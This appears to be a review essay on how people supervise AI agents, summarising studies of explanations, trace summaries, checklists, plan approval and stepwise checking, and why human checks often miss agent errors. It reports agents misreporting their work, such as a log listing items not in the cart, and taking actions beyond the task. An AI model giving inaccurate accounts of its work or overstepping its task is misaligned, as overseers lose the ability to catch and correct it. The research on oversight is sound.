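A supervisor may contribute to the joint task only by taking over at the right moments. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes a setting in which a person can interrupt a learned agent at any time. Each takeover carries a fixed penalty and lasts for a fixed number of steps. It is worthwhile, roughly, if the person would outperform the agent by more than that penalty. If driving Robot 3 by hand loses 20 points because nobody is watching the other robots, the operator should do it only if the expected gain is more than 20.

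The operator therefore needs to know where the agent performs badly. There may be no time to explain each situation as it arises, so Menkes and colleagues show people selected examples of the agent's behaviour beforehand. A program gives each possible set of examples, S, a score:

Score(S) = average of log P<sub>S</sub>(a | s)

To calculate it, the program trains a simple model on only the examples in S to imitate the agent. P<sub>S</sub>(a | s) is the probability that this model gives to the action a that the agent took in situation s, and the average covers recordings that weren't used to train the model. The program tries many sets and keeps the one with the highest score. The idea is that examples that help a program predict the agent should also help a person predict it.

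An experiment with 160 people tested the method on a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy of only speeding up or only slowing down. Each person watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. For each of ten pairs of paused clips, they then chose the clip in which they would take over. Five pairs had a right answer, and people who had seen the high-scoring set did better on those pairs (p = 0.02).

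This is encouraging, but every group saw examples, so even the better set may be no more useful than no examples. The participants also didn't drive the car. And because every question required exactly one takeover, someone who would take over every ten seconds could still get full marks. The test measured whether people could recognise the worse moment (sensitivity, in signal detection theory), but not how readily they would intervene (bias).

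In an earlier pilot study, people who saw a crash among the examples tended to associate the agent with other scenes of crashes, regardless of its speed or lane changes. An operator who has seen Robot 3 fall down the stairs may likewise worry about stairs and overlook its trouble with shadows.

### Before the task or during it

People may be too busy to read explanations during play, so Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested showing them between rounds of Overcooked. The 50 participants, split into five groups, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could study the agent's decision tree between rounds, and another played with the same agent without seeing the tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores.

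Lack of time is therefore not the whole problem. But the trees had only two and three endings, so people could probably work out most of their contents by watching the agent. A more complicated agent would be a better test.

| Experiment | When people got the information | What it told them | Effect on the joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, 2022 | During play | The agent's current action, or its decision trees | Status line helped novices, explanations slowed experts |
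| Amitai and colleagues, 2025 | During play | What the agent believed about the person's goal | None found |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026 | During play | The agent's current subtask | None found |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2024 | Between rounds | The agent's decision tree | None found |
| Pandya and colleagues, 2023 | Before play | A joint strategy | Faster first game, no difference with a new partner |
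| Bowers and colleagues, 2025 | Before play, by document or practice | How the agent works and what it is good at | Similar scores, good strategy adopted sooner |

Explanations given before the task seem to help most at the start, until people who didn't get them catch up through practice. That early advantage would hardly matter in a game that people play every week, but it matters much more at a collapsed building, where there may be no second attempt.

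No experiment in the table gave people the same information both before and during the task, so the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and content. Some information, such as the gas reading at the door, is available only during the task. It would be sensible to teach the operator beforehand what each robot can do and who does what, and to use messages during the mission only for departures from that plan.

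In the study by Bowers and colleagues, eight of the people who read the document needed one or two missions before they could use the information in it, and most participants found the agent's priority formulas too complicated to use in play. The researchers recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment. The practice group was more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, having tried this when nothing was at stake, but it also reported more effort and frustration than the other groups.

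### Knowing the reasons or knowing what to do

The landmark explanations made the first game faster, even though they covered only who should go where and in what order, not why the robot preferred one strategy to another. A good joint strategy can raise a team's score considerably. In one of the Overcooked kitchens of Paleja and colleagues, two simple programs that passed each other ingredients scored 408 points without any information about each other's reasons, while two that worked separately scored 306.

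The same study had a group that could edit the agent's tree between rounds. In that kitchen, these people did better than those who could only look at the tree. Editing let them change how the team worked as well as see how the agent behaved. Even so, a more capable partner helped these teams more than a more understandable one. Teams whose partner was controlled by a neural network, which nobody could inspect or edit, did better than every other group in one kitchen and all but the editors in the other.

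*Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach that learns how teams behave and gives advice during the task. Teams scored higher with the coach, even after the researchers deducted a penalty for each intervention. People with and without the coach gave the robot teammate similar ratings, which suggests the coach improved teamwork without changing what people thought of their partner.

A strategy is useless, however, if the agent can't carry out its part. Paleja and colleagues also tried passing ingredients across a counter to an agent from earlier research. The agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored nothing. A warning that the agent couldn't handle this would have been more useful than any account of its reasoning. In the surveillance study, 13 participants likewise said they valued knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses, but 23 valued knowing how it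 made decisions, because this let them anticipate what it would do.

These experiments support teaching people a joint strategy and the agent's limits more than teaching them its reasons. But the tasks mostly stayed the same from round to round, so a good routine was enough and knowing the reasons could add little. Reasons should be most useful when the routine breaks down. For example, if Robot 3 stops halfway through carrying the injured man, knowing that it was supposed to take his feet doesn't help the operator work out why it stopped.

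A fairer experiment would teach one group the strategy, another the agent's reasons, a third both and a fourth neither. After several rounds, the researchers would block a route or give the agent a faulty sensor, and measure how quickly each team recovered. If knowing the reasons helps, the groups that learned them should recover faster. The last game of Pandya and colleagues came closest to this, but it changed only the partner, not the maze.

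## Experiments with people who supervise language-model agents

A programmer whose agent is editing files, or an office manager whose agent is matching invoices, sees mostly text, whereas a person who plays a game beside an agent can usually see what it is doing. For agents that operate a browser or other software by clicking and typing, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing a plan before starting, asking for confirmation before risky steps, explaining actions, and letting the user interrupt or take over.

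Magentic-UI, an experimental system from Microsoft, lets the user edit its plan before the run. During the run, it shows a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. It asks for approval before taking an action that the user couldn't undo. At the end, it gives an answer and summarizes how it got there.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, these developers relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full reviews. Whether a spot check is enough depends on how easily people find mistakes in what the agent shows them.

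### Three errands at once

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had used agents before.

In the first study, participants had Magentic-UI do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, step in and try again. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 savings calculations were wrong.

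The agent's mistakes were small. In six of the ticket calculations, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the right answer. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the section it needed, although the heading was visible on the screen. In the one incorrect pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

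The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Ten of the twelve results were wrong, a high error rate that reflects the agent and the person together. The study had no runs without supervision, so the number of mistakes the participants prevented is unknown. The right answer was also hard to define. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three people who raised this each wanted a different calculation. One participant got five of six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". The researchers were lenient about such choices when they counted the ten wrong results.

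Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried to shorten it.

### A flowchart, a cited summary or a checklist

The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

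Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, two where the agent's answer was wrong and one where it was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
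|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. People who used the checklist did best, but they also took longest and went back to the full trace most often. Some of the checklist's advantage may therefore come from the extra time they spent looking.

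A bigger problem is that each summary was tested on different tasks. The first column therefore compares two wrong answers with two other wrong answers, and one unusually well-hidden mistake could account for much of the gap. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study, so they already knew the system. The result is a good reason to develop the checklist further, but it is weak evidence that checklists work better than flowcharts in general.

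### Why a reasonable process misleads

The participants' written comments are more informative than the percentages. Several who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process had looked sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose an office agent's flowchart lists the same steps any accountant would follow: open the invoices, find the matching payments, and compare the amounts. If the agent opened last month's payments, every match is worthless, but the flowchart looks the same as if it had opened the right file.

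A reasonable-looking process is only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. In a hypothetical example, half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a right answer and 80% of runs with a wrong one. A supervisor who sees a reasonable process should then be 54% sure of the answer, up from 50%. If a list of requirements shows no problem in 95% of the right runs but only 50% of the wrong ones, a clean list should make the supervisor 66% sure, which is still far from safe.

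People also took the mere presence of evidence as a reason to accept an answer. Some thought they had checked everything when they had skipped screenshots. A summary of what the agent did can't easily show what it failed to do, such as visit a better source. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries suggested confidence where there was none.

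Leaving out the process didn't work well either, because participants found the checklist hard to follow without knowing what the agent had done and in what order. So people need to see the process to understand the details, but they tend to judge the answer by the process alone.

### Faster, surer and no better at catching mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist and the full trace on one screen. Clicking a requirement or assumption brought up the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if it had left them unclear, and a red cross if it had contradicted them.

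Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser to check anything they liked, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
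| Confidence after accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports that accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), and the counts in the first two rows are inferred from its averages. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The vehicle experiments showed the same pattern.

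The time to catch a wrong answer fell by 41 seconds (g = −0.65), a useful saving if it is real. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true saving could be zero. Confidence among people who had missed an error rose by a larger amount (g = 0.85), but the interval, 0.01 to 1.88, nearly includes zero. Both calculations treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

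The last two rows of the table show the most worrying result. With the new interface, people were as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the ordinary trace, they were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer, and in everyday work that doubt might have prompted a second look.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made the ticks and highlights by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, they ticked that requirement. A tick made this way looks like independent confirmation, but it only repeats the agent's claim. Real software could make the same mistake, along with others.

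### Reading the reasoning itself

A supervisor could read the model's reasoning instead of the summaries, assuming the reasoning faithfully reflects what drove the answer. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, separate from the Overcooked study, in which verbose reasoning traces could impair people's performance. The participants were also bad at judging their own performance, so they may not have known that the traces were hurting it.

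Interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggest why long reasoning is hard to use. Participants who looked for errors in models' reasoning found it too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some checked the initial plan, some checked the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several ended up checking steps with a web search or against what they already knew.

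The form of the reasoning also affects how interpretable people find it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies, each with a different kind of trace. People rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret than summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or traces generated by a conventional program and guaranteed to be correct. These ratings don't measure how well people understood the traces.

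*ReTrace* (2025) compared the raw text of a model's reasoning with two visual versions, a timeline and a diagram of nested boxes. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the boxes. The questions were easy to check, which left almost no room for improvement, so the study can't show whether visual versions would help on a hard problem. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated hesitation and self-checking in a model's reasoning, a clue that a tidy summary would remove.

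### Approving plans and steps

An interface can also require the user to take part in the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is by far the largest study of this kind, with 248 participants. A language-model agent planned an everyday task and then carried out the plan in a simulation, one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

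The agent turned each main step of the plan into a single action, so it could miss one of the transactions in a step like "buy the euros and sell the dollars". Participants who spotted such a step could split it in two. During execution, participants who disliked an action could describe the problem or fill in the right action by hand.

Taking part helped people fix the agent's bad plans and wrong actions, which improved the results on some tasks. On other tasks it made the results worse, because people's edits could spoil a good plan. It also required a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

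He and colleagues expected that working on the plan would make people better at telling good plans from bad ones, but it didn't. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and gave credit for trusting a top-quality plan or distrusting any other. The researchers suspect that participants accepted flawed plans because the plans sounded plausible. This is much the same problem as with the reasonable-looking flowchart, except that here it arose before the agent had done anything.

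The study's model and choice of tasks limit the result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, and today's plans probably contain fewer mistakes that a careful reader could find. The three tasks that people considered risky (two financial transactions and a television repair) all started with a flawed plan, while the three low-risk tasks all started with a correct one. The study therefore can't show whether the stakes or the flaws caused any difference in how people behaved on the risky tasks.

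*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines several ways to divide control between the person and the agent. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the strategy affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more than whether they could correct them. A designer may therefore be able to prevent some of these actions by choosing when the agent has to stop, but the person must still recognise the rest.

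Approval can also be weak evidence of agreement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others, on web pages designed to manipulate the user. They supervised by watching a playback of the agent's work. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. This setup is realistic, but the record doesn't show whether people who let the playback continue agreed or weren't paying attention.

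A fair test of approval requests also has to include actions that people should allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the task and 7 that went beyond it. People wrote rules in advance to allow or block certain types of action. Such rules spare the user many interruptions, but some of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories that the rules covered.

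### A spreadsheet that stops at every step

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and fills, and a reason. The user can ask a question, correct that one step or let PISTA continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

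Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each task had five parts.

| | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the parts completed | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of an instruction | 28 words | 13 words |
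| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 2.9 | 4.4 |

People understood the agent's work better when it stopped at each step, and they could correct it with shorter instructions. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. But the spreadsheets were hardly any better, and the difference in problems found was also small. PISTA itself pointed out some of those problems.

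The richer explanations are a benefit. People described more steps and formulas with PISTA, but with the other version they talked mainly about where the agent had gone wrong, and a supervisor may need that more.

Participants also reported that PISTA's steps resembled what they would have done themselves. One went ahead because the steps "matched with what I wanted to do". This can help, since a step that doesn't match stands out, but people in the flowchart study gave the same reason for accepting wrong answers. Another PISTA user trusted it more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

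Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because it compared checking during the run with a poor form of checking afterwards. The version of the agent that did the whole task in one go gave people only a summary to review.

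### Web pages as evidence

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to improve how people review an agent's work. They first examined 96 runs in which web agents looked up information or navigated websites. The agents took about 12 steps per run, but only a quarter of those steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and dead ends.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It opens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A user of HANSEL sees the location on the page and can change it there, without setting up the whole search again.

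Fourteen people did four tasks with HANSEL and four others with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full trace. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than judging whether an answer is correct.

People who got the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and reported less effort with it. Participants got the right answer in 82% of cases with HANSEL and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times out of 28 without. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale with HANSEL.

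So another well-designed tool saved time and raised confidence, but its effect on accuracy was much less clear. HANSEL still seems the more promising approach, because a live web page doesn't depend on the agent's account of it. If the agent claims to have searched in Detroit, the page shows whether it did. If the agent answers from memory, there are no pages to show, which is itself a warning sign.

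HANSEL's choice of pages remains a weak point. It found 86% of the relevant pages, and users have no easy way to notice the ones it missed. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

### During the run or afterwards

Nobody in these studies compared a good way of checking during the run with a good way of checking afterwards, on the same tasks and with the same agent. The closest one can get is to set the experiments side by side:

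| Experiment | People | When they checked | Agent's model | Effect on the result | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 | Before and during | GPT-3.5-turbo | Better on some tasks | Trust no better matched to quality |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 | During | Gemini 3.0 Flash | About the same | More trust |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Afterwards | GPT-5 | Same number of errors caught | More confident, even when wrong |
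| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Afterwards | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | No significant difference | More confident |

Sabouri and colleagues argue for checking an agent's work while it runs because an error obvious at one step may be invisible in the finished work. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that people hand work to an agent so that they don't have to pay attention to it. Approving every step uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

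Both are right about some kinds of work, and a rough calculation shows where the line might fall. Suppose an office agent takes ten steps. Checking each one takes 30 seconds, or 5 minutes in all, and correcting a mistake on the spot takes 1 minute. Reviewing the finished work takes 2 minutes, but a mistake found at that point costs 10 minutes to put right. If a share p of the runs contains a mistake, the average times in minutes are

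5 + p for checking during the run, and 2 + 10p for checking afterwards.

They take equal time when a third of the runs go wrong (p = 1/3). Checking afterwards is quicker when fewer go wrong, so this argument for it gets stronger as agents improve.

But the calculation assumes that people find every mistake either way and can undo it. A manager can't always recover money an agent has sent to the wrong account, so a payment should wait for approval no matter how rarely the agent is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the person has time to check each step, and someone running four agents often won't.

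A mixed arrangement therefore seems best, in which the agent stops before anything hard to undo and whenever it has to make an assumption that could change the result, and the user reviews everything else at the end. For example, the question about living in Washington State came up only when the agent reached the ticket page, so more careful planning would not have settled it. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably several at a time. The agent still has to recognise when it is making an assumption, and nobody has shown that it can do so reliably.

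These experiments probably make supervision look easier than it is. In the two studies where participants checked the agent's work afterwards, the researchers had selected the answers so that half were wrong, and participants knew that their job was to check. At work, an agent may be right for days, and the vehicle experiments suggest that people check a reliable agent less. Several participants told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wouldn't put so much effort into checking in everyday life. But people at work know their own invoices and programs, and could notice a mistake that a stranger would miss.

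*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is designed to address some of these problems. Participants supervise an agent on six programming tasks while glasses record where they look. The researchers planted an obvious defect in two tasks, a silent one in two others, and none in the last two. They distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what people did to look for evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). A programmer who read every line and felt thorough could score well on the first two and still approve the payment program with the defect in it.
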